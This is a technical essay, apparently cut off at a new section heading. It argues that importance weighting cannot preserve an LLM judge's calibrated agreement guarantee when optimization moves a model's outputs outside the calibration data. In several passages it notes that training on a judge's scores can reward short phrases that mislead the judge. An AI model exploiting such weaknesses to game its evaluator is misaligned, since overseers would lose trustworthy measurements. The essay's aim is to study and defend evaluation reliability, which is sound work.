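# Why importance weighting cannot restore an AI judge's guarantee for outputs its calibration data do not cover

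## What a judge's guarantee promises and how reweighting is meant to preserve it

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models in place of a human reader. Developers use judges because human labels are slow and expensive to collect, while a judge can compare a million pairs of chatbot answers, too many for human annotators. But a judge sometimes picks the answer that most people would reject, and it can do so with high confidence.

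Some researchers deal with this by letting the judge *abstain*, which means returning no verdict and passing the case to a human or a stronger judge. They then prove a bound, called an *agreement guarantee*, on how often the remaining verdicts disagree with people. The share of cases on which the judge does not abstain is its *acceptance rate*. A judge that abstains on nearly everything can satisfy almost any guarantee, so the bound and the acceptance rate need to be read together.

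The proof needs a *calibration set* of outputs that have both a judge verdict and a human label. The model that wrote them can be treated as a *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The *calibration policy* produced the labelled outputs, and the *new policy* produces the ones the judge evaluates now. The two policies diverge once developers optimize the model, for instance by training it on the judge's own scores, and the human labels then describe a model that is no longer in use. Because new labels cost money, the standard statistical repair is importance weighting, which keeps the old cases but weights each one by how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce it than the calibration policy was. It is less clear whether this can work when the calibration policy seldom or never produced the outputs in question.

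Suppose throughout that a developer has 500 human-labelled outputs and wants the judge's accepted verdicts to agree with people at least 90 percent of the time. The developer tolerates a 10 percent chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a threshold that misses this target. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested its procedure with these same settings on summaries of online posts.

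### How Trust or Escalate sets the threshold

The judge compares two answers to a prompt and attaches to its verdict a confidence between 0 and 1. To get the confidence, Jung and colleagues prompt the judge several times, each time with a handful of human preferences as examples, and average the resulting probabilities. The judge returns its verdict if the confidence reaches a threshold λ and abstains otherwise. The developer wants a λ for which

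P(judge agrees with human | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. In the running example α and δ both equal 0.1, which invites confusion. α is the disagreement rate that the developer will put up with among accepted verdicts. δ is the chance, over the random draw of the calibration set, that the procedure picks a λ whose true disagreement rate is higher than α.

For a candidate threshold λ, the procedure counts the calibration cases that pass it, n, and the number of those in which the judge and the human disagree, k. The ratio k/n estimates the disagreement rate, but it can be low by chance even when the judge is poor. The procedure therefore uses the exact binomial upper bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. This bound is the highest true disagreement rate at which the probability of k or fewer disagreements in n cases is still at least δ. If the bound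 is no higher than α, the threshold passes.

Suppose 200 cases pass and the judge disagrees with humans on 14 of them, or 7 percent. If the true rate were 10 percent, there would be 14 or fewer disagreements about 9 percent of the time. That is less than δ, so the threshold passes. With 15 disagreements, that probability would be about 14 percent and the threshold would fail, even though the observed rate of 7.5 percent is still below the 10 percent target.

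A developer who tested hundreds of thresholds and kept the most generous one that passed would have hundreds of chances to accept a bad threshold, one whose true disagreement rate exceeds α, by luck. Jung and colleagues instead start from the strictest threshold (0.999, say), work downwards, stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed. With this order, the search can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes the test. The binomial bound lets this happen with probability at most δ.

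*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, a 2026 paper, objects that the framework assumes disagreement falls as confidence rises, and that this may not be true in practice. The objection seems to affect mainly the acceptance rate, because the argument about the first bad threshold does not need the assumption. A judge whose most confident verdicts are poor will fail near the top of the list and then abstain on everything below as well.

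### Twenty-two cases

How little evidence can pass the test? The best record that n accepted cases can show is no disagreement at all. A judge with a true disagreement rate of 10 percent would produce that clean record with probability 0.9ⁿ, and the test demands that this be no more than 0.1. Now 0.9²¹ is 0.109 and 0.9²² is 0.098. So 22 accepted cases without a disagreement are the least that can certify the target. With 21 the judge has to abstain on everything, however good it is. (For the same reason the search has to begin at a threshold that at least 22 cases pass, or it fails at the first step.) Every disagreement raises the requirement:

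| Accepted calibration cases | Most disagreements that still pass | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 100% |
| 38 | 1 | 97.4% |
| 52 | 2 | 96.2% |
| 100 | 5 | 95.0% |
| 200 | 14 | 93.0% |

With 500 labels this looks like no obstacle, and it was not one in the original experiments. On the summaries, Jung and colleagues chained three judges (Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo), each passing cases to the next when its confidence was low. A chain has to divide δ among its judges, so each of the three needs 33 clean cases, whereas a single judge needs 22. The accepted verdicts reached 90 percent agreement in 90.8 percent of 1,000 random splits of the data, about the 90 percent that δ = 0.1 guarantees, and the chain accepted 55.7 percent of cases. Taking GPT-4-turbo's confidence at face value, by accepting every verdict it rated at 0.9 or above, met the target in only 42.0 percent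 of splits.

They also tested a change of policy. They split a set of human-judged chatbot conversations so that no model had answers in both parts, then calibrated on one part and tested on the other. At the 90 percent target, the method still succeeded in 90.7 percent of runs, with an acceptance rate of 31.8 percent. At an 85 percent target, the acceptance rate was 55.4 percent, compared with 63.2 percent without the change of models. These results are encouraging for swapping one ordinary chatbot for another, but they are weak evidence about optimization, because both parts came from the same chat platform and the experiment did not train any model to get favorable verdicts from the judge.

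*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a recent successor to *Trust or Escalate*, offers a guarantee that is easier to meet. It keeps a running total for each candidate threshold. At α = 0.1, each accepted calibration case adds 0.1 if judge and human agree and subtracts 0.9 if they disagree. The threshold qualifies once the total reaches 1, so ten accepted cases without a disagreement are enough. This guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, whereas *Trust or Escalate* promises that at least nine calibration sets in ten will each give a good threshold. On three benchmarks of human preferences, disagreement among accepted verdicts averaged between 9.7 and 9.9 percent, just under the 10 percent limit. Acceptance rates ranged from 24.6 percent for a small judge on the hardest material to 98.3 percent for a larger one on the easiest. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026),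 by the same three authors, returns to the exact binomial bound and lets an unsure judge search the web before it abstains.

### The assumption underneath

All of these procedures assume that the calibration cases resemble future cases. The precise condition is usually *exchangeability*, which means that every reordering of a sequence of random cases is equally probable. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and the binomial count in Trust or Escalate assumes this stronger condition of independence.

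*Split conformal prediction* shows most plainly what exchangeability provides. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the method, which returns a set of labels instead of a single verdict. It uses one part of the data to build a score that is high when a label looks implausible for a case. For a judge, the score could be the negative of the probability it gives to that label. The method then computes the score of the true human label for each calibration case. It sorts those scores and, with 500 calibration cases and a 90 percent target, takes the 451st smallest as the threshold. For a new case, the prediction set contains every label whose score does not exceed the threshold.

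If the new case is exchangeable with the 500 old ones, its true label's score is equally likely to hold any of the 501 ranks, so it falls among the lowest 451 with probability 451/501, or just over 90 percent. This is the *coverage probability*, the chance that the set contains the true human label, and ties can only raise it. The guarantee holds regardless of the judge's quality, but a worse judge produces larger sets. When a judge chooses between answers A and B, a set containing both is an abstention. A threshold is *vacuous* if it is so conservative that the set always contains every label, because the guarantee then holds but the judge never chooses an answer.

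Coverage probability differs from agreement among accepted verdicts. If the judge abstains on half the cases, the sets for those cases contain the true label automatically, so a 10 percent miss rate overall can mean a 20 percent disagreement rate among the verdicts it does give. Both kinds of guarantee fail for the same reason when new cases come from a different source than the calibration data. Badshah and colleagues list "strategic model behaviors" among the things that may weaken their guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* that the guarantee of a related method, which filters false claims out of generated text, did not hold under distribution shift.

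### Counting old cases as if they were new

Importance weighting starts from an identity that takes one line to prove. Let h be any quantity that depends on an output, such as 1 if the judge disagrees with the human and 0 if it agrees. Write p(x) for the probability of an output x under the calibration policy and q(x) for its probability under the new one. Then

average of h under the new policy = Σ q(x)h(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · h(x)

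and the last sum is the average, under the old policy, of h multiplied by the *weight* w(x) = q(x)/p(x). No approximation is involved. An average under the new policy simply is a weighted average under the old one.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the outputs come in two kinds, plain and elaborate, and the judge accepts all of them. The calibration policy writes plain answers 80 percent of the time. The judge disagrees with humans on 5 percent of plain answers and 20 percent of elaborate ones. Among 500 calibration cases there are then 400 plain ones with 20 disagreements and 100 elaborate ones with 20 disagreements, which makes 8 percent overall. Now optimization turns the model into one that writes the two kinds equally often. A plain case gets the weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and an elaborate case gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted count of disagreements is 20 × 0.625 + 20 ×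 2.5 = 62.5 out of 500, or 12.5 percent. That is exactly the disagreement rate under the new policy, and the developer learns that the judge has slipped below 90 percent agreement without paying for one new label. (If the judge abstains on some cases, the developer has to weight both the disagreements and the accepted cases before dividing one by the other.)

The identity has two conditions. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, state both in their version for language-model judges.

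The *invariance assumption* is that an output of a given kind has the same chance of being misjudged whichever policy produced it. Statisticians call this situation covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. Suppose the new policy's elaborate answers contain a trick that makes the judge disagree with humans on 40 percent of them. The true overall disagreement rate is then 22.5 percent. The weighted calibration data still give 12.5 percent, because none of the elaborate answers in them contain the trick.

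Afrin and Shihab prove that no procedure using old labels and new unlabelled data can guarantee that the judge's probabilities are right in a new setting, unless something restricts how labels behave there. Their proof uses two situations that look identical in everything the procedure can observe but differ in the human labels. Any procedure must treat both alike, and its average calibration error is 0.25 or more in at least one of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that when a judge's error rates are estimated once and reused for other models, even moderate variation in those rates across models noticeably distorts the estimates, especially comparisons between models.

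What counts as a "kind" of output determines how demanding the invariance assumption is. If x is the complete text, the assumption is mild, because a human who reads the same words should give the same label whoever wrote them. But complete texts hardly ever repeat, so the probabilities p and q can differ enormously. If x is a rough description such as "elaborate", the weights stay moderate, but the guarantee then depends on a stronger invariance assumption.

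*Absolute continuity* means that the new policy produces nothing the calibration policy could not, so p(x) must be positive wherever q(x) is. Otherwise the weight divides by zero, and no calibration case can represent the missing output. The condition requires only that the calibration policy could produce each output. An output it would produce once in a billion attempts meets the condition, but a set of 500 calibration cases would almost certainly not include it.

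### Where reweighting works

When both conditions hold and the two distributions overlap well, reweighting preserves the guarantee. In the classic demonstration, *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues used 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils, each with five physical properties such as angle of attack. They fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated prediction intervals with a 90 percent target on another quarter, and kept half for testing. To create a shift, they resampled the test half so that points with certain values of two properties appeared more often. They chose the resampling formula themselves, so they knew the weights up to a constant factor, which cancels.

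Tibshirani and colleagues tested ordinary split conformal prediction over 5,000 random repetitions. Its average coverage was 90.2 percent on unshifted test data and 82.2 percent on shifted data. When they set the threshold by counting each calibration score in proportion to its known weight, average coverage on the shifted data rose to 90.8 percent. With weights estimated from unlabelled data, it was 91.0 percent. The weighted results varied more between repetitions than results without a shift, which they attributed to a smaller effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted cases to which the weighted set is equivalent.

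This is a success for reweighting, and any argument against the method has to account for it. But the shifted points all came from the original data, so the calibration set contained points similar to each of them.

The 90.8 percent is also an average over repetitions, which is a weaker guarantee than the one in Trust or Escalate. A weighted count of disagreements no longer follows a binomial distribution, so the exact binomial bound does not apply to it directly. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by keeping each calibration case with probability w(x)/b, where b is an upper limit on the weights, and discarding the rest. The cases kept behave like a labelled sample from the new distribution, so the bound applies to them. In tests on nine shifts in image data, a version that allows for errors in the weights stayed within its error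 limit, while existing methods did not.

The method keeps only about 500/b of the 500 cases, where b is the largest weight. With the plain and elaborate answers above, b is 2.5, so about 200 cases remain, which is plenty. These are all 100 elaborate cases and roughly 100 of the plain ones. If b were 25, about 20 cases would remain, too few to certify 90 percent agreement even if the judge matched the human on every one.

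### The argument against the repair

That last calculation is the starting point for a general argument that reweighting cannot restore a judge's guarantee after heavy optimization. The argument has four premises.

1. Weighting can only reuse calibration cases. It changes how much each human label counts and never adds a label for an output that the calibration set lacks.
2. Optimization moves a model's outputs towards regions where calibration cases are rare or absent. This is a claim about how models behave in practice, and its force depends on how hard the developer optimizes.
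3. The weights then concentrate on a few cases. The handful of old outputs that resemble the new ones get very large weights, and the other labels count for next to nothing.
4. With so few cases carrying the evidence, the threshold becomes vacuous, and a judge that is to keep its guarantee has to abstain.

If all four hold, the developer can either accept the abstentions or keep the judge's verdicts by making an assumption about the new outputs that has not been tested against human labels.

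## What it means for an output to lie outside the calibration support

A calibration set of 500 outputs leaves out nearly everything a language model could write, and most of those omissions do no harm. Whether an omission matters depends on why the output is missing.

The calibration policy's *support* is the set of outputs to which it gives positive probability. An output outside the support is *impossible* under that policy, so a bigger calibration set from the same policy would not contain it either. An output is *rare* if it is in the support but the policy almost never produces it. An output is *reworded* if its exact text is new but the features that decide whether the judge gets it right, such as length or style, already appear in labelled cases.

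### Where impossible outputs come from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Exponentials are never zero, so every token has a positive probability. A token that scores 20 below the top one, for example, is about two billionths as probable. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so it is positive too. A model that samples directly from these probabilities could write any text within its length limit, including a page of random letters. Absolute continuity then holds, and any output within that limit that is missing from the calibration data is rare rather than impossible.

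Developers often cut off the improbable tokens, though, because one bad token can ruin an answer. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) defines the two usual methods. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Suppose five tokens have probabilities of 50, 30, 15, 4 and 1 percent. With p = 0.9, the sampler keeps the first three, so it cannot produce any answer that has the fifth token at this point.

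An output can lie outside the calibration support even when both policies use the same sampler setting. If optimization raises the fifth token from 1 percent to 30 percent, the new policy's sampler keeps it, but the calibration policy could never have produced it. A developer can miss this by computing the token's ratio from the two models' raw probabilities, which gives 30. The true ratio is infinite because the calibration sampler gave the token zero probability.

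The same mismatch occurs in reinforcement learning when a model generates answers with a truncated sampler but the training code computes probabilities without truncation. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed training software, technical reports and public recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclosed their training sampler, 7 had the mismatch and did not correct it. In the paper's tests, importance ratios left 98 percent of the resulting drift in the model's entropy (how widely it spreads its choices) after one update, and amplified the drift sevenfold over four updates. These results concern training rather than judges, but the weights fail there for a related reason.

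*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two fixes: applying the same cut-off when computing the new probabilities, or switching truncation off when generating. For a judge, the shared cut-off would mean certifying only answers the old sampler could have produced. Switching truncation off while collecting calibration outputs seems the better choice and has little downside, but the outputs it makes possible would still be rare. The fifth token, for example, would appear at that point only once in a hundred times.

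Some outputs are impossible under the old policy at any sampler setting. If developers calibrate on answers of at most 400 tokens and later raise the limit to 2,000, the labelled data contain no complete 1,200-token answers. If they later give the model a search tool and the judge reads the search results along with the answer, the old policy could not have produced a record that includes those results.

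### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose 30 percent of the new policy's outputs are impossible under the calibration policy, and call this set the uncovered region. Everywhere else, the judge disagrees with humans on 5 percent of outputs, whatever its confidence. In the uncovered region, the judge could agree with humans on every output (the good world) or disagree on every one (the bad world).

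The developer has 500 labelled outputs from the calibration policy and unlimited unlabelled outputs from the new policy, and knows every weight exactly. None of the labelled outputs lies in the uncovered region. The two worlds differ only in the human labels there, so the judge's verdicts and confidences are the same in both. Everything the developer can observe therefore has the same distribution in both worlds, and any procedure will accept outputs from the uncovered region equally often in both.

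How often can it afford to? Let s be the share of new outputs that the procedure accepts outside the region, and a the share that it accepts inside. In the bad world, a 90 percent agreement target requires

(0.05s + a) / (s + a) ≤ 0.1, which rearranges to a ≤ s/18.

Even if the procedure accepts everything outside the region, so that s = 0.7, a can be at most 0.039. That is about one in eight of the outputs in the region, and the procedure can afford those only because the judge does better than its target elsewhere. If the judge disagreed with humans on exactly 10 percent of the other outputs, the procedure would have to abstain on the whole region. It would have to do so in the good world as well, where the judge is never wrong there. (When a guarantee may fail for one calibration set in ten, as in *Trust or Escalate*, the procedure may exceed this limit equally rarely.)

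Afrin and Shihab's impossibility proof leaves room for an assumption about the labels, but the usual one, invariance, does not help. It holds in both of the proof's worlds because the uncovered region contains no output that both policies produce.

### What the weighted estimate reports

If the new policy produces the covered outputs in the same proportions as before, each of the 500 calibration cases has a weight of 0.7. The 25 disagreements among them have a total weight of 17.5, so the estimated disagreement rate is 3.5 percent. If the developer rescales the weights to average one, as is common, the estimate is 5 percent. The true rate in the bad world is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 100 = 33.5 percent.

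The 30-point shortfall is an instance of a general result. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves it for systems, such as recommenders, that learn from logs of past choices. A weighted average is off by exactly the expected reward on the actions that the system that produced the logs never took. Clipping the weights or otherwise reducing their variance does not remove this error, because it is a bias.

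More data from the same source does not help either. In one of their examples, rewards run from −1 to 0, and a good policy earns −0.1 on average while a bad one earns −0.7. If the bad policy takes unlogged actions at least 60 percent of the time, a learner with unlimited data may still pick it. The same could happen to a developer who compares optimized models by their weighted disagreement rates. Leaving an output out of the count of disagreements has the same effect as counting it as an agreement, so a model can look better just because more of its outputs are missing from the calibration data.

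The 475 agreements count for 332.5 after weighting, or 66.5 percent. Adding the 3.5 percent of disagreements gives 70 percent, and the missing 30 percent is the uncovered region. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, in general, the average weight and the uncovered share add up to one in expectation. A developer with exact weights can therefore estimate how much of the new policy's output is uncovered, but not whether the judge is right about that output.

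An average importance weight below one can reveal that some outputs lie outside the calibration support, but rescaling the weights to average one removes this signal. Weighted conformal prediction also rescales its weights. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume absolute continuity, which excludes uncovered outputs from their guarantee for covariate shift.

The error that a violation of absolute continuity can cause is proportional to the share of new outputs that are impossible under the calibration policy. If that share is one in 10,000, the estimate is off by at most 0.01 percentage points. Satisfying absolute continuity does not necessarily make the estimate more accurate.

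### Rare outputs

Suppose the calibration policy sometimes writes outputs from the region, with a small total probability ε. The two worlds then produce different data only if at least one of the 500 calibration cases falls in that region. The chance that none does is (1 − ε)⁵⁰⁰.

| Probability of the region under the calibration policy (ε) | Expected cases among 500 | Chance of no case at all | Average weight in the region |
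|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | infinite |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 99.95% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 95.1% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 60.6% | 300 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 0.7% | 30 |

If the calibration policy writes such outputs one time in a million, absolute continuity holds and every weight may be finite. But the data are identical in the two worlds 99.95 percent of the time, so any procedure will behave almost the same in both. For the judge's guarantee, a region this rare is practically the same as one the policy never reaches. Even at one in a hundred, the developer would expect only about five labelled cases from the region, and certifying it by itself at 90 percent agreement takes 22 without a disagreement. To expect 22, the developer would need the policy to write such outputs 4.4 percent of the time.

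Moderate weights do not always make a guarantee possible. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider an operator who wants to certify both a maximum error rate and a minimum acceptance rate. They assume covariate shift and an upper limit on the weights, but not that the operator knows the weights. They prove that under these assumptions alone, no procedure can reliably certify both, however many samples it has. Some further structure is necessary, such as a fixed list of categories within which the weight is constant. When they calibrated a question-answering system on SQuAD, a standard dataset, and applied it to questions about news articles, their procedure did not issue a certificate. The need for further structure is separate from the problem of missing support, and it disappears as the required acceptance rate falls to zero.

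### Why longer outputs overlap less

The weight of a text is a product with one factor per token:

w(x) = ∏ q(token | earlier tokens) / p(token | earlier tokens)

Small differences in token probability multiply over the length of an answer. If the new policy makes each token 5 percent more probable than the calibration policy did, the importance weight of a 200-token answer is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

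When new outputs have large weights, the calibration data will contain few or no outputs like them, and showing this requires no assumption about language. If an output's weight w(x) is at least W, the calibration policy's probability of producing it is q(x)/w(x), which is at most q(x)/W, where q(x) is the new policy's probability. Summed over all such outputs, these probabilities come to at most 1/W, so the calibration policy produces outputs with weights of at least W at most 1/W of the time. If most new outputs have weights above 1,000, then 500 calibration cases will contain, on average, at most half a case with a weight that high.

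Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, give a proposition about how fast typical weights grow. They assume that tokens are independent and that the two policies differ by the same amount δ at every token, where δ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the token ratio over the new policy's outputs. The divergence for a text of L tokens is then Lδ, and they conclude that the calibration policy's probability of producing typical new outputs falls exponentially with Lδ.

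They call δ = 0.03 a tiny difference. Under their assumptions, it gives a typical new output a weight of about 20 (e³) at 100 tokens, 400 at 200 tokens and 3.3 million at 500 tokens. Roughly half of the new outputs have at least that weight. By the argument above, 500 calibration cases would include at most 12 that match this half at 100 tokens, and at most 0.6 at 200 tokens.

They also ran a simulation with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens and exact weights. They counted an output as typical if its average log-probability per token was in the top 90 percent for the new policy's outputs. For medium and large shifts, the share of calibration outputs that were typical fell from above 80 percent at 25 tokens to below 1 percent at 400, and the error of the weighted estimate grew 20- to 50-fold. With the smallest shift, the share stayed above 70 percent for longer.

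Real text may not behave this badly. The proposition has only a proof sketch, and real tokens depend heavily on one another. If optimization mainly changes an early decision, such as whether to refuse a request, and the rest of the answer then continues much as before, the weight stops growing after the first few tokens.

The result also depends on how "typical" is defined. A new policy that chose every token uniformly at random would make all texts of a given length equally probable, so every calibration output would count as typical, however long it was. The exponential fall therefore also requires the calibration outputs to look improbable under the new policy. Optimization that narrows a model's range of answers tends to meet this condition. In Landesberg and Narayan's experiment with real models, between 19 and 49 percent of calibration outputs were typical of policies that differed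 meaningfully from the calibration policy. This overlap is poor, but much greater than in the simulation, where it collapsed.

A second result does not assume that tokens are independent. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) compares people who received a treatment with people who did not, using many measured characteristics for each person. Translated to text, its *strict overlap* condition applies to an output drawn at random from an equal mix of old and new outputs. Even someone with perfect knowledge of both policies must never be more than, say, 99 percent sure which policy wrote it. This is equivalent to keeping all weights between 1/99 and 99.

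Such a limit caps the total divergence between the two distributions, here at about 4.5, however many characteristics there are. The total is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each characteristic given the earlier ones or, here, one for each token given the earlier tokens. The average divergence per token in an answer of L tokens can therefore be at most about 4.5/L, which is 0.009 for 500 tokens.

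Only the upper limit on the weights matters for a judge, because it does no harm if the new policy rarely produces some old outputs (weights near zero). Dropping the lower limit hardly loosens the cap. If no weight exceeds b, the average log-weight, and so the total divergence, cannot exceed log b, which is 4.6 for b = 99. The limit is tighter for the developer with 500 labels. The method of Park and colleagues keeps about 500/b cases, and at least 22 are needed, so b can be at most about 23 and the total divergence at most about 3.1. At 0.03 per token, answers longer than about 105 tokens would exceed that limit.

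One response is to drop the outputs where overlap fails, which for a judge means abstaining on them. D'Amour and colleagues show a limit on how many outputs can remain. If a classifier can tell old outputs from new ones with 99 percent accuracy, at most 20 percent of the old and new outputs combined can have weights between 1/19 and 19.

However, they prove only what strict overlap requires of long descriptions, not that real distributions violate it. They also identify an exception. If the two distributions differ only in some simple summary, and are identical once that summary is fixed, overlap in the summary is enough. The plain and elaborate answers in the earlier example could fit this exception. If optimization changes only how often the model writes each kind, and not how it writes them, the weights stay at 0.625 and 2.5 for answers of any length.

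### When only the wording is new

Because of that exception, reworded outputs need not be a problem. Almost every new answer is a text nobody has labelled, but if the judge errs on 20 percent of elaborate answers whatever their wording, 100 labelled elaborate answers are good evidence of how likely it is to err on the next one.

A developer can justify treating an output as merely reworded in two ways, which need different evidence. The first is to claim that the policies differ only in how often they produce each kind of answer. The developer can test this with unlabelled outputs, for instance by checking whether a classifier can tell old elaborate answers from new ones. The second is to claim that the chance of a misjudgment depends only on the kind of answer. This claim can hold however the wording changes, but the trick in the earlier example would make it false, and testing it requires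 human labels on new outputs.

Medical and social researchers face a choice similar to the one between full texts and rough descriptions. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that adjusting for more characteristics makes hidden differences less worrying but overlap less plausible. The book also mentions a philosophical difficulty with people who could never have received a treatment, which is that it is unclear what their outcome under it would mean. This difficulty does not arise for AI judges, because a human can still label an output that could never have appeared in the calibration data.

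Experiments with images show that weighting can sometimes work on unfamiliar examples if their features are familiar. Park and colleagues distinguish *rate shift*, such as calibrating on day and night scenes and then driving only at night, from *support shift*, where the new images fall outside the old range. Their tests of support shift included photographs with synthetic corruptions and with small changes designed to fool a classifier. The method stayed within its error limit on these too. But they had trained the network on unlabelled images from the new domain to make its features for the two domains more similar, and they suggest computing the weights from such features for stability. This approach depends on the features having the same relation to the labels in both domains, and a developer would have to claim the same about the judge.

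### Can the developer extrapolate?

The bad world above is extreme, and a critic may reasonably object that it isn't worth taking seriously. A judge that agrees with people on 95 percent of covered outputs is unlikely to be wrong about every uncovered one. Similar outputs should have similar error rates, so the labelled cases should provide some evidence about the error rate on similar uncovered outputs.

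*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) splits the quantity of interest into a part that the data identify and a part that they do not. If we assume only that an error rate lies between 0 and 100 percent, the overall disagreement rate in the example could be anything from 3.5 to 33.5 percent. The paper then adds a smoothness condition, which is that the expected outcomes for two cases differ by at most a constant L times the distance between them.

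Suppose each uncovered output lies at a distance of 0.5 from a covered one with a 5 percent error rate. With L = 0.2, the error rate is at most 15 percent in the uncovered region and at most 8 percent overall, so the judge meets its target. With the same labels but L = 0.5, these limits rise to 30 and 12.5 percent, and the judge is no longer guaranteed to meet its target. Khan and colleagues recommend varying L to see how much a conclusion depends on it, and using knowledge of the subject to choose the distance measure. They call the alternative, trusting a fitted model's predictions outside the data, a "strong and unverifiable assumption".

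Extrapolation often works. In tests on image and credit-card data by Sachdeva and colleagues, methods that filled the gaps with a regression model's predictions performed well when the model was good. But performance dropped substantially when the researchers withheld some input features from the model, and the methods had no safeguard against this. A developer who simply trusts a good judge is making the strongest extrapolation assumption, that the error rate is the same for all outputs. D'Amour and colleagues make the equivalent point about medical treatments. If the effect is the same for everyone, overlap in any part of the population is enough to estimate it.

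Such an assumption may well be reasonable for an ordinary change of chatbot, and the results of Jung and colleagues on unseen models support it. It is harder to defend when developers have trained the new policy on the judge's own scores. Adding a short phrase that misleads the judge may barely change a text by most measures of distance, and training rewards such phrases. The smoothness constant would then have to be large, making the limits on the error rate too wide to use.

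Extrapolating to outputs outside the calibration support may still be right in a given case, but it requires an assumption about how the judge behaves on those outputs. Importance weighting neither supplies that assumption nor tests it, because the weights are the same whether the assumption is true or false.

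## How optimization enlarges the weights and shrinks the usable calibration data

Even if the calibration policy could have written everything the new policy writes, reweighting makes the 500 labels count unequally. An old answer that the new policy would almost never give gets a weight near zero, so its label contributes almost nothing. The number of labels that stay useful depends on how hard the developer optimizes the model and on the optimization method.

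### Effective sample size

Take N calibration cases with fixed weights w₁ to w_N, and suppose that each contributes an independent measurement with variance σ². The weighted average of the measurements then has variance

σ² · Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)²

An ordinary average of m measurements has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

and this m is the *effective sample size*. It equals N if all the weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single weight dwarfs the rest. In the earlier example of plain and elaborate answers, 400 cases had a weight of 0.625 and 100 had a weight of 2.5. That gives 500²/781.25, or 320 cases.

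Tibshirani and colleagues checked this measure in their airfoil experiment. In each repetition they computed the effective sample size, then ran ordinary conformal prediction on unshifted data with only that many calibration points. Coverage varied about as much as with the weighted method, so the smaller effective sample size explained the extra variation.

The formula is still an approximation, because real weights aren't fixed and are related to the measurements. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) starts from a more basic definition, the number of direct draws from the new distribution that would give an equally precise estimate. Deriving the formula from this definition requires ignoring a bias that can matter in small samples and making two further approximations. The resulting formula does not depend on the quantity being averaged.

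This can matter a lot for a judge. In the example, disagreements are four times as common among the heavily weighted elaborate answers as among the plain ones. Calculating the variance directly shows that the 500 weighted labels estimate the disagreement rate about as precisely as 245 fresh labels would, so 320 is too high.

The effective sample size also has two versions, which give different answers when weights are extreme. The population version is N divided by the average squared weight under the calibration policy. If that average is 5,000, then 500 labels are worth a tenth of one label from the new policy. The sample formula above can never give a value below 1, because Σwᵢ² is at most (Σwᵢ)². Elvira and colleagues consider it a major defect that the formula cannot detect an estimate with infinite variance. The calculations below use the population version, and the *usable fraction*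 is one divided by the average squared weight.

### Keeping the best of n answers

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest form of optimization to analyze. The model writes n answers to a prompt, a scoring model rates them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. The new policy is the distribution of the answers kept this way.

Let u be the quantile of an answer's score, meaning the share of the calibration policy's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. For a random answer from the calibration policy, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's quantile is below u only if all n answers fall below u, which has probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the winner's probability density, n·uⁿ⁻¹. The calibration policy's density is 1 everywhere, so the weight is

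w = n·uⁿ⁻¹

The average squared weight is the integral of n²·u²ⁿ⁻² from 0 to 1, which is n²/(2n − 1). The usable fraction is therefore (2n − 1)/n². Out of 500 labels, this leaves the equivalent of about 61 at n = 16, 16 at n = 64 and 4 at n = 256.

At n = 64, an answer at the 99th percentile has a weight of 34, one at the 90th percentile has a weight of 0.08, and one in the middle has a weight of almost zero. The 25 labelled answers with the highest quantiles carry about 96 percent of the total weight, while the lowest 450 together carry about 0.1 percent.

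This derivation assumes that scores do not tie and that no single answer has a noticeable probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact distribution for a model with a finite number of possible answers, and their formula implies that no weight can exceed n. Because of this limit, the method of Park and colleagues can also be used. It keeps each calibration case with probability w/n, so it would retain about 31 of the 500 cases at n = 16 and about 8 at n = 64.

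Increasing n also brings diminishing returns. Beirami and colleagues prove that the winner beats a single ordinary answer, according to the same score, at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Going from 16 to 64 raises that limit from 94 to 98.5 percent but leaves the developer with only a quarter of the usable labels.

### Training towards a reward

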